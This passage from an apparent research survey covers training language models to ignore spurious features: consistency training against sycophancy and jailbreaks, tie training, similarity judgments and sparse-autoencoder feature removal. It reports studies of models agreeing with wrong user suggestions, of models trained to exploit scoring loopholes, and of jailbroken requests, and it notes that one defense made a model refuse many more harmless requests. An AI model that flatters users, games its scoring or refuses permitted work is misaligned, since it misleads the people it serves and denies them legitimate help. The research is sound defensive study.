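A second theorem needs no stand-in, so it is more interesting for features that nobody can name. It uses several annotators and keeps only the features that influence all of them. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of underlying features, that every annotator uses every relevant feature, and that no spurious feature influences everyone. Ng and colleagues did not test this version on text, and its conditions look hard to meet. The doctors in Harries's study were influenced by only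 about four of thirteen facts on average, and this method would drop a relevant fact if even one doctor ignored it. If all annotators prefer longer answers, the method keeps length, because it cannot distinguish a shared bias from a shared value using their choices alone.

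## Consistency training and the cost of ignoring too much

Counterfactual invariance is easiest to train when both versions of an input exist, and a developer can create the second version for a language model by adding one sentence. For example, the developer can ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with "I believe the answer is B" in front. The added sentence is a *cue*, text in a prompt that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Models often switch to B even when B is wrong, which is a form of *sycophancy*, or undue agreement with the user. They often don't mention the cue when they explain their answer, as the shoppers didn't mention the position of the stockings.

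*Consistency training* takes the model's own answer to a prompt without the cue and trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is added. Nobody has to know the right answer or say why the cue should not count. The pair of prompts defines what the model should ignore, which is whatever differs between them.

### Four things to match

The variants differ in which part of the model's processing has to match. Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, matches the words of the answer. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then maximizes the probability of that same answer y when the cue is present:

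BCT loss = −log p(y | prompt with cue).

Activation consistency training, or ACT, matches the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it with the loss

ACT loss = average over t and l of ‖h_tl(prompt with cue) − h⁰_tl(clean prompt)‖².

Here h_tl is the activation at word position t and layer l, and h⁰ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share. Before training with this loss, Irpan and colleagues checked on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, whether matching activations would help. When they copied the clean activations into the run with the cue at every layer, the model resisted a wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

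A third variant, AttCT, comes from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026). It matches attention patterns, which determine how much each part of the model draws on each earlier word.

The fourth, rate matching or RMCT, comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). It samples many answers to both prompts and compares how often the model gives the answer named in the cue. If that rate is p with the cue and q without it, a sampled answer earns

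reward = −(p − q)(y − p),

where y is 1 if the answer is the one in the cue and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model chooses B 70% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. An answer of B then earns −0.15 and any other answer earns 0.35, so training pushes the rate down until the two match. The reward leaves the rest of the response free. It therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to stop mentioning the cue in its reasoning, although such pressure can still arise indirectly.

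### Sycophancy and jailbreaks in Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues applied BCT and ACT to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The cue was a user's preference for a wrong answer in one set of runs and a *jailbreak* in another. A jailbreak is text wrapped around a harmful request to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. For the jailbreak runs, they kept only requests that the model refused without the added text and answered with it. The last two columns each average two tests.

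| Training | Resists a wrong suggestion | Accuracy without a suggestion | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 5.7% | 75.5% |

The gain on sycophancy was small, partly because the model already resisted most suggestions. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, BCT raised resistance from 62% to 74%. The gain on jailbreaks was large, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The test used only 191 of these requests, and they were chosen to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the table shows. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would fix the problem, but they warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

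Training a model on its own answers can avoid a loss of accuracy. When Gemini was trained on answers from a much older model instead, its accuracy without a suggestion fell from 90% to 66%. But every suggestion in the sycophancy tests was wrong, so a model that ignored all suggestions would have scored perfectly.

### Correct cues and moved cues

Users are sometimes right, so Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked whether training preserves the influence of correct suggestions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with all four methods on the same 1,213 questions, always placing the cue before the question. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true.

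All four methods made both models follow wrong suggestions less. On Llama, the share of known answers that a wrong suggestion overturned fell from 56% to 35% with BCT and to 4% with RMCT. Other kinds of cue were harder to suppress. BCT even made Llama more susceptible to an argument for a wrong option, which succeeded 74% of the time, up from 51%.

To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly without a suggestion, both before and after training. They then suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the suggestion.

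| Model and method | Correct cue, before → after | Wrong cue, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

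Training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Before training, the models adopted correct suggestions only two to ten points more often than wrong ones, so they lost little ability to tell the two apart. But they did lose most of the benefit of a knowledgeable user's suggestions.

The effect also depended on the cue's position. With the cue before the question, as in training, ACT cut Llama's following of wrong cues by 93%. The reduction was 70% with the cue just before the answer options, 10% just after them and 7% at the end of the prompt. With the cue at the end, BCT made Llama follow wrong cues about a fifth more often than the original model did. RMCT held up best on Llama, where its reduction fell from 97% to 62%. Its apparent robustness on Gemma came mostly from a preference the model had developed for answering D. If training had taught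 the models that a user's opinion is not evidence, the opinion's position would hardly matter. They learned something narrower, so they ignored correct suggestions in one position while still following wrong ones in another.

Gupta and colleagues had earlier identified a few *attention heads*, small components that move information between positions in the text, that carry a cue's influence to the answer. For the errors that cues still caused after training, they reset these heads to the values they have without a cue. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Before training, the same operation corrected 82% of errors for Gemma and 65% for Llama. So cues still affected the answer through these heads after training. For ACT and AttCT, most of the change was in earlier layers, which suggests that training reduced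 what reached these heads.

These models are small and give one-letter answers, whereas BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason step by step. The advance predictions also did not cover many of the comparisons, including the one in the table. But Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Khanna in which two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, trained with a target equivalent to BCT's, agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

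### Why ignoring the cue always wins

The result follows from the objectives. Each method penalizes some difference between what the model does with the cue and what it does without it, so a model that ignores all cues avoids the penalty. A model that follows only correct cues is penalized whenever a cue corrects one of its mistakes, even though a developer would want to keep that behaviour.

How much a suggestion should count depends on how often the person making it is right. Suppose a question has four options, the model gives B a 25% chance, and the user says B. If this user is right with probability r, and otherwise equally likely to name any of the three wrong options, Bayes' rule gives

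P(B | user says B) = 0.25r / [0.25r + 0.75(1 − r)/3] = r.

If a user guesses at random (r = 0.25), their suggestion should not change the model's confidence in the suggested answer. If the user is right 80% of the time, that confidence should rise from 25% to 80%, and consistency training would push it back to 25%. In the training data of Gupta and colleagues, the cue was correct for 239 of the 1,213 questions, or 20%, which is no better than guessing. Ignoring the cue was sensible there, but the model receives no instruction to ignore only users who guess.

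Their figures can be used to estimate roughly when the training improves accuracy overall. Averaged over wordings and positions, ACT made Llama follow correct cues 25 percentage points less often on questions it would otherwise get wrong, and wrong cues 19 points less often on questions it would otherwise get right. Llama answered about 55% of questions correctly without a cue. If users are right a fraction u of the time, regardless of whether the model is, training lowers accuracy by 0.45 × 0.25 × u by making Llama ignore correct cues, and raises it by 0.55 × 0.19 × (1 − u) by making it ignore wrong ones. These effects cancel when u is a little under a half, so training would make Llama less accurate for users who are right more often than that.

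Gupta and colleagues also tried to fix BCT by choosing its targets according to whether the cue was right. They kept the model's own answer when it was correct, used the correct answer when the model was wrong but the cue was right, and dropped the remaining examples. Gemma's rate of following correct cues fell by 24 points, compared with 38 under the original BCT, but its rate of following wrong cues fell by only 23 points, compared with 30. The effect was weaker but no more selective. This is probably because the model can recognize a correct suggestion only by judging the answer itself, which is hard for a model that got the question wrong.

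Other work tries to keep models open to good corrections by changing the training objective. According to Gupta and colleagues, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found that training a model only to resist persuasion makes it worse at accepting useful persuasion, while training on preferences between responses can teach it when to accept. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) uses cues that are right half the time and rewards correct answers whatever the cue, and its models maintain their performance when the cue is right. But this method requires knowing the correct answers, and the main attraction of consistency training is that it doesn't need them. There may be no answer key for questions of taste or value.

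### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training also assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they trained a model on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. After this training, the model also confirmed wrong answers.

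Applying ACT to such models raised sycophancy by 19 percentage points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. BCT raised it by 10 points, but the direction of the effect varied too much between runs for the increase to be statistically significant. Both methods worked well on some other faults. In models trained to exploit loopholes in how their work is scored, ACT reduced the behaviour by 55 points and BCT by 49. Neither method had a significant effect on models that had learned a spurious link between the topics and scores of restaurant reviews.

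Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to how the models behaved before training. Irpan's models were usually not sycophantic on clean prompts, so copying the clean answers spread good behaviour, whereas Africa and Mani's clean answers often contained the fault. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the sample clean prompt in their paper is just a request for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. They also suggest that sycophancy persists because it looks the same from prompt to prompt, while exploiting loopholes takes many forms, and consistency training favours stable behaviour.

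The danger may be limited in practice. Across the methods tested, sycophancy increased by about 20 points in base models, which haven't been trained to act as assistants, and by close to zero in versions that have. Still, comparing prompts with and without the cue can't reveal a tacit bias that a model shows on every prompt.

### Features that matter only sometimes

User suggestions are among the features that a model should ignore in some situations and use in others. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, give the example of a self-driving car and the speed of the car in the next lane. If the other car runs a red light or slows down to turn, the self-driving car should not copy it. But if the other car brakes at a pedestrian crossing, there may be a pedestrian the self-driving car cannot see. A model trained to ignore the other car's speed will drive on at the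 crossing, and a model trained always to use it will run red lights.

Methods that look for features with a stable relation to the label, such as invariant risk minimization, fail for the same reason, since they would discard the neighbour's speed everywhere. Ghosal and colleagues instead ask for a judgment about each example:

1. People mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples.
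2. A first model learns from these marks to predict which features matter in any example.
3. A second model learns the task itself, while training deletes or scrambles whatever the first model predicts to be irrelevant.

They tested this on bird photographs in which the background usually matches the bird. The background is useful when the bird is blurred, but a model should ignore it when the bird is clear, because some waterbirds appear on land. With marks on 10% of the examples, accuracy on the worst group was 73%, compared with 67% for ordinary training and 60% for the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues. Recording the context of every photograph did no better than marking 10% of the examples.

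The most realistic test used recorded traffic, where people had marked which cars and pedestrians mattered to the driver. The model had to predict a vehicle's path after the researchers had removed everything people considered irrelevant. With marks on 20% of the annotated scenes, the average error fell from 0.817 to 0.774. Deleting irrelevant road users only in the marked scenes gave an error of 0.801, so predicting the marks for other scenes accounted for more than half of the gain. But the test measures agreement with the annotators. If they overlooked a braking car that mattered, the model would learn to ignore it too.

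Annotators can therefore indicate which features a model should ignore in a given context, at least when they can point to the feature. Ghosal and colleagues argue that judging one scene is easier than dividing a dataset into contexts. Judging single scenes also suits tacit judgment, since a driver may know that the braking car matters in this scene without being able to state the rule. Peng and colleagues also limited judgments to single cases, treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only to the comparison at hand.

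The model must also be able to recognize the context. A pedestrian crossing is visible in the scene, and the first model predicted people's marks correctly 85% of the time. Whether a user's suggestion is correct is not visible in this way, but prompts do contain some useful signs. "I believe the answer is B" gives no reason, while "I ran your code and it crashed on line 12" reports evidence. Annotators could easily mark which kind of statement a prompt contains, and developers could then apply consistency training only where the user gives no reason.

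### The case for broad invariance

Marking examples takes work, and some features should almost never affect a model's answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models much more widely for consistency between related prompts, mainly because many faults are invisible in any single answer. A reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable until someone sees the same model give the opposite reply to a user with the opposite opinion. Training that scores each answer separately can't address such faults directly.

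They also argue that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right one, and that training on some kinds of consistency might spread to others, as training on some instructions taught models to follow instructions in general. The position results of Gupta and colleagues count against such spread from narrow training on one cue, but not necessarily from training on many. When they varied the cue's position during BCT, the effect did extend to the end of the prompt on both models, although on Llama it was only half as strong when the cue came first.

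Broad invariance is easiest to justify when a feature is almost never evidence and following it does serious harm. For example, wrapping a request for a weapon in a role-playing story does not make the request acceptable. Pres and colleagues give a similar example: a user's apparent race or gender should not change the answer to most questions. In these cases, occasionally losing useful information seems a reasonable tradeoff.

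Pres and colleagues do not want models to be perfectly consistent. They acknowledge that a model could satisfy a consistency objective with vague, cautious answers that never contradict each other, so they recommend combining it with ordinary training for helpfulness. They consider it an open question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. Their framework can also express exceptions, because it takes the form "if two prompts stand in relation R, their answers must stand in relation S." For sycophancy, R holds when two prompts mean the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and S requires the answers to mean the same thing.

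Annotators find it hard to explain how they judge whether two prompts "mean the same". A model should ignore a user's preference for answer B when solving an equation, but it should consider a preference for vegetarian food when recommending dinner. Pres and colleagues anticipate the objection that their proposal only shifts the difficulty to specifying such relations. They reply that relations are easier to specify than correct behaviour, and that language models can judge them at scale.

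## Ties and similarity judgments

People can also compare answers. If an annotator reads two answers to the same question and calls them equally good, the pair is a *tie*, and the differences between the answers do not matter, at least when taken together. The annotator need not have noticed those differences or be able to describe them. Just as some doctors could recognise weights they had not stated accurately, an annotator may recognise equal quality without being able to explain it.

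Moya and colleagues presented a method called *tie training* at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Its ties are pairs of equally good answers to the question asked, whereas the neutral pairs in RRM and CROME count as ties because the answers are on the wrong subject.

### How a tie removes a weight

Tie training needs no new objective. The developer adds each tie to the training data as an ordinary preference pair and picks the winner at random. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss has the same form as CROME's penalty on ties:

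tie loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where m is the *margin*, the first answer's score minus the second's. If m = 0, either label costs 0.69. If m = 2, the label that agrees with the model costs only 0.13, but the opposite label costs 2.13, so the average rises to 1.13. The slope of the loss is ½ tanh(m/2), which is positive when m is positive and negative when m is negative. Training therefore always pushes the margin towards zero, where the loss is smallest.

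In the accuracy-and-length example, two equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of length have a margin of b, so the tie loss drives b to 0 and a becomes 2. These weights don't conflict with the original comparisons, so even a small share of ties gives the right weights.

A single tie is less informative when the answers differ in several ways. Suppose a model gives weight b to length and weight c to bullet points, and one answer is one unit longer but has one unit fewer bullet points. The tie gives b − c = 0, which the model can satisfy by rewarding both features equally. If in a second tie the longer answer also has one unit more bullet points, then b + c = 0, so both weights must be zero. Ties can rule out many features only if those features vary in many combinations across the ties.

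### Why unlimited comparisons leave a weight on length

When length and accuracy are only partly correlated, the analysis by Moya and colleagues leads to a formula for the weight on length. For each training pair, let x be how much more accurate the chosen answer is and y how much longer it is. Choose units so that x² and y² both average 1, and let ρ be the average of x × y. With unlimited data and small score differences, training gives

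b = 2 × (average y − ρ × average x) / (1 − ρ²).

The number of pairs does not appear in the formula. The numerator compares the *mean bias* (average y) with the *leakage* through correlation (ρ × average x).

Suppose x and y both average 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. Then a and b are both 0.13, so length counts as much as accuracy. If chosen and rejected answers had the same average length, b would be −0.13, and the model would penalize length. b is zero only when y averages 0.05, as it would with ideal Bradley-Terry annotators.

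Ties change the balance. Their random labels make the average difference in length zero, and their accuracy doesn't differ, so they add nothing to the numerator. They do add to the denominator. If ties make up a share s of the data and their squared length difference averages t, the formula becomes

b = 2(1 − s) × (average y − ρ × average x) / [(1 − s)(1 − ρ²) + s × t].

| Training data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
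|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 30% ties, t = 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 30% ties, t = 5 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The weight on accuracy rises towards 0.2, the value it would have if length were left out. Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five relevant and five spurious features. As they added ties, the distance between the weights on the relevant features and their ideal values fell to about a fifth of its original size.

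### Neural networks and hotels

The formulas assume a linear model. To test a neural network, Moya and colleagues scrambled the relevant and spurious features together so that the network could not read off either kind directly. With only ordinary pairs, its accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25% however many pairs it received. When a quarter of the data were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%. Ties helped little in small training sets, where the shortage of data was the larger problem.

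The researchers then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between two hotels for a traveller. A hotel's true value depended on its price, location, star rating and amenities. Seven spurious features, including the street number, the size of the lobby and the age of the building, correlated almost perfectly with the true value in training. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal true value. In *high-contrast* ties, one hotel had the best possible spurious features and the other had the worst. In *low-contrast* ties, the spurious features followed the small difference in true value. When ties were used, they made up 30% of the data.

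| Training | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, a tenth of them high-contrast | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties also saw more data, but that cannot explain the whole gain, because models trained with high-contrast ties scored ten points higher than those trained with the same number of low-contrast ties. In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations by 11 points, half the 22-point gain from making them 50% of the data.

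Even the best model did not become invariant to the seven features, since its accuracy changed when their correlation with value changed.

### Which ties help most

A tie changes the weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), so it has no effect if the model already scores the two answers as equal. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose a few good ties from a large pool.

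The more exact method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, accounting for how the other weights readjust when one of them moves. Because of this readjustment, some ties can increase that reliance. In a linear model, the estimates had the right sign for 99.8% of the ties tested, including every tie predicted to increase that reliance.

The method that takes less work is to train a model on ordinary pairs first, then pick the ties to which it gives the largest margins, in either direction. Under some assumptions about how the ties vary, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 has about twelve times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

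The approximate method did about as well as the exact one, and better on one task. In the linear model, 100 ties chosen this way gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones. On a version of the hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 chosen ties gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In another task, a language model had to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and the safe responses usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. Chosen ties gave 68.4% accuracy on this task, and random ties gave 59.3%.

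Moya and colleagues made these ties by altering known spurious features, and they acknowledge that the method assumes a pool of reliable ties. This assumption matters more for chosen ties than for random ones. If a hurried annotator calls a good answer and a bad one equal, a model that has learned the difference will give them a large margin, and the selection rule would then be more likely to pick that mistaken tie.

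### Asking which behaviours are alike

A tie is a judgment that two things are equally good. People can also judge that two things are alike without having a view about which is better. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, use such similarity judgments to teach a robot which features matter before it learns anyone's preferences. They do this because people may be unable to break down what they care about into features they could teach one at a time.

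A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most similar. In one example, two movements look different but both keep a mug close to the table and far from a laptop, so the person picks those two. Training turns each movement into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and adjusts the lists so that similar movements end up close together. If d is the squared distance between two lists, A and B are the similar pair and C is the odd one out, the loss is

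max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α) + max(0, d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α),

where α is the smallest acceptable gap. The robot then learns rewards from ordinary preference pairs, using the representation as input. The same representation can serve someone who wants the mug kept away from the laptop and someone who wants it close.

A similarity judgment excludes a feature less strictly than a tie does, because a tie requires two scores to be equal, whereas a similarity answer only requires one distance to be smaller than another. Suppose A and B are equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of length, and C matches A in length but is two units less accurate. Let the squared distance be p × (accuracy difference)² + q × (length difference)². With α = 1 and p = 1, the loss is zero for any q up to 3, so the representation can still give length considerable weight. Only further triples with larger differences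 in length would push that weight toward zero.

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL on a simulated arm. Each movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, but only four underlying features mattered. With 100 similarity answers, SIRL did no better than an untrained network, but with 1,000 it predicted preferences better than every alternative. Representations learned from preference pairs were often worse than untrained ones, perhaps because they had picked up spurious features.

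Ten people then gave 100 similarity answers each. The resulting representation predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network. It also worked nearly as well for a person whose answers the researchers had left out. But only two features were relevant, the distances to the table and the laptop, and the researchers described both to the participants beforehand. The study therefore shows that people can convey features through similarity judgments, but it doesn't show that they can convey features they have no words for.

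### The odd one out

Image models offer a larger test in which nobody listed the features. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people say the starfish is the odd one out, but most image models choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

Cognitive scientists had already collected millions of such judgments, but they covered only a few thousand images. Models trained directly on so few images quickly overfitted and lost earlier skills. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, worked around this in three steps:

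1. They added a small adjustable layer to an existing image model and trained only that layer on the human judgments. This *teacher* agreed with people 61.7% of the time on new triples, where disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%.
2. The teacher judged millions of triples drawn from a much larger collection of images.
3. They trained other image models to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

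The greatest change was in triples from broadly different categories, where guessing would give 33%. The original models agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of these triples, and the retrained models on 66% to 69%. Individual people agreed with one another 62% of the time. In one of the original models, lizards were close to plants and fruit with the same texture or colour. After retraining, they were close to other animals.

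Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases where the models had to learn categories from one labelled image each. Accuracy also improved under distribution shift, and by up to 9.5 points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. So people's judgments of similarity reduced the models' reliance on surface features that nobody had asked them to exclude. However, most of the training triples came from the teacher rather than from people, and the teacher could have passed on its own errors.

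### When the judge is misled

All these methods assume that people call the right things equal or alike. Suppose annotators are swayed by length, with true weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for length. They will call two answers equally good when one is three units longer but one unit less accurate. That tie gives 3b − a = 0, and together with a + b = 2 it yields a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, so tie training reproduces the annotators' bias. This is still better than the even split of a = b = 1, but the developer wanted b = 0.

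Tie training's developers accept this limit. They intend the method for models that learn the wrong rule from sound judgments, and do not claim that it can correct biased judgments. Careful judging may help somewhat. If people who take their time are less swayed by length than those who labelled the original pairs, their ties will lower the model's weight on length, but only to the level of their own bias.

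Moya and colleagues also reply that ties need not be exact. In their simulations, tied pairs that differed slightly in relevant features still removed most of the reliance on spurious ones. In the two-feature formula, if the squared accuracy difference within ties averages 0.1 and ties are 30% of the data, the weight on accuracy falls by only about 4% once length no longer counts. But the small differences in the simulations were unrelated to the spurious features. The simulations do not cover a judge swayed by length, who errs in a consistent direction by overlooking the same fault whenever the answer is long.

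Letting people declare a tie may nevertheless be safer than forcing them to choose. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, and 60% of annotators pick the longer one when forced to choose. Training on those choices gives b a value of about 0.4, whereas training on a tie gives zero. The shoppers who compared identical stockings also had to choose. If they had been able to answer "no difference", their answers could have excluded position even if nobody suspected that it mattered, although nobody knows how many would have given that answer.

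### Features that do not vary

A tie in which both answers have the same length gives b × 0 = 0, which is true for any b. Ties therefore reduce the weight only on features that differ within the tied pairs. This is a particular problem when a spurious feature closely tracks quality. If more accurate answers are always longer, equally accurate ones will have the same length, and natural ties will provide no evidence about length. Someone then has to create a tied pair with different lengths by padding an answer.

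Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to get the necessary variation. A developer who knows the spurious feature can change it directly. A developer who only suspects certain features, such as style and formatting, can vary all of them while keeping the content the same. A developer who suspects no particular feature can use answers from other prompts, as RRM does, or collect varied ties and rely on many features differing by chance.

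Collecting varied ties is the most attractive option for tacit judgment because it could exclude features that nobody has thought of. The linear theory supports this possibility, since it does not require anyone to identify the features. But the experiments with neural networks and language models do not test it, because in all of them the researchers knew the spurious features and used that knowledge to build the ties. Nobody has yet shown that ties chosen by ordinary annotators suppress a feature that neither they nor the developer had in mind.

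### Alike for what purpose?

Another problem with similarity judgments is that two things can be alike for one purpose and different for another. Someone sorting photographs by colour might reasonably separate the cat from the fox and the starfish. Someone comparing chatbot answers might call two explanations alike because they cover the same points in the same order, even though one contains a serious mistake. Training a representation on that judgment would bring the two explanations closer together and could lose the difference in accuracy. In SIRL, the representation stays fixed while the robot learns rewards, so later preferences could not restore information the representation had lost.

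Bobu and colleagues see the dependence on purpose as partly an advantage. A preference for one task may ignore a feature that matters in another, whereas a similarity judgment can reflect the whole range of tasks a person has in mind. But they admit that some participants struggled to weigh the two features against each other, and that some changed their minds about which movements were alike when they changed the viewing angle. Questions are also harder to answer when several important features change at once. Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing later questions based on what the robot has learned so far, so that each question covers fewer features.

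This problem affects ties less because "equally good" already states the purpose, but ties still depend on the prompt. An annotator may rightly call a short and a long answer equal when the question is general, but not when the user has asked for one sentence. A reward with a single fixed weight on length cannot fit both judgments, but a neural reward model can if its training data include enough prompts where length matters.

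## Asking people to reject features found inside a model

An annotator who cannot list what she ignored may still recognise an irrelevant feature when someone shows it to her, much as Reilly and Doherty's students recognised their own weights. Researchers can therefore train a model first, then find out which features it uses and ask a person to reject the ones that should not count.

The features have to come from the model's activations, lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Because only a few patterns are active at once, many of them correspond to one recognisable property of the text, such as words associated with women. In symbols,

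activations = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + constant + ε,

where each v is a pattern, or *internal feature*, f is how strongly it is active, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Training makes ε small while penalising the total of the f's, which drives most of them to zero.

### Professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such a dictionary to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly and nothing in the labels favoured profession over gender. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

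1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance depends on each internal feature, and keep the features with the largest effects. There were 67.
2. Have a person judge each one, by reading the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely. The researchers rejected 55 as irrelevant to profession.
3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with those features still removed.

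For the first step, setting thousands of features to zero one at a time would take too long. If m measures the classifier's performance, the effect of removing feature i is roughly

−fᵢ × (slope of m with respect to fᵢ),

and a program can calculate the slopes for many features at once. Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points, which made the estimate more accurate.

They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, a classifier that ignored gender would have 50% agreement with gender. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy.

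| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier that sees only similarity to a set of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Removing 55 internal features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
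| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although it used no additional labels. The accuracy-and-length example shows why retraining helps. If training has settled on a = b = 1, rejecting length leaves a = 1, and the model predicts that 73% of annotators prefer the better answer when the true figure is 88%. Retraining without length raises a to 2.

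Choosing features by human judgment did as well overall as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. But the judges were the researchers, who had built the training data so that gender would mislead the classifier. Gender is also easy to recognise in a list of words. The experiment shows that people can remove a spurious feature without data that separate it from the label, although most other methods need such data. It is weaker evidence that people would find a feature they did not expect.

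### Replacing the human judge

Reading passages for dozens of features is slow, so Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to do it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. For each internal feature, the model read five passages and five words the feature promotes, then scored from 0 to 4 how strongly the feature related to a concept such as "nurse". After the researchers refined the model's instructions using 60 examples they had labelled themselves, its agreement with the researchers was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

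The language model tended to miss real connections. SHIFT deletes features that seem unrelated to profession, so this error removes useful evidence. The researchers therefore kept any feature that scored at least 1.

The method still worked on Pythia-70M. Accuracy on profession rose from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses, and from 63% to 88% for architects and journalists. These are the best results from any autoencoder tried, and a developer without balanced test data would not know which one to pick.

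On a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the classifier had mostly learned profession, even though gender fitted the training labels equally well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test and removed profession, which raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses. Both tests used the same data and procedure, and only the judge's instructions determined which feature was spurious.

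### Removing features during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier after it has learned the wrong rule. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes rejected directions from the activations during training, so that the model never learns to depend on them. Mu and Chen (2026) say in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* that the method is meant to suppress unintended generalizations such as gender bias.

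Mu and Chen use the same idea to predict which intensive-care patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. The training notes contain templates, separators and standard phrases that can predict death in one collection of records without reflecting a patient's condition. A language model labels each internal feature as clinically relevant or as an artefact of the paperwork. At one layer, training then replaces the activations h with

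h − Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ,

where the sum covers the rejected features, zⱼ is how active feature j is, and wⱼ is its pattern. The layers up to that point stay fixed and the later ones learn from what remains. In the accuracy-and-length example, this amounts to fixing b = 0 before training starts.

The subtraction doesn't remove anything the autoencoder failed to capture. Mu and Chen present this as an advantage because it preserves clinical information missing from the dictionary, but it also preserves any artefacts the dictionary lacks.

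Their method predicted deaths better than ordinary fine-tuning of the same models. But the test notes came from the same collection as the training notes, so paperwork can still help predict deaths in them. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would do with another hospital's templates.

### Inspecting the preferences themselves

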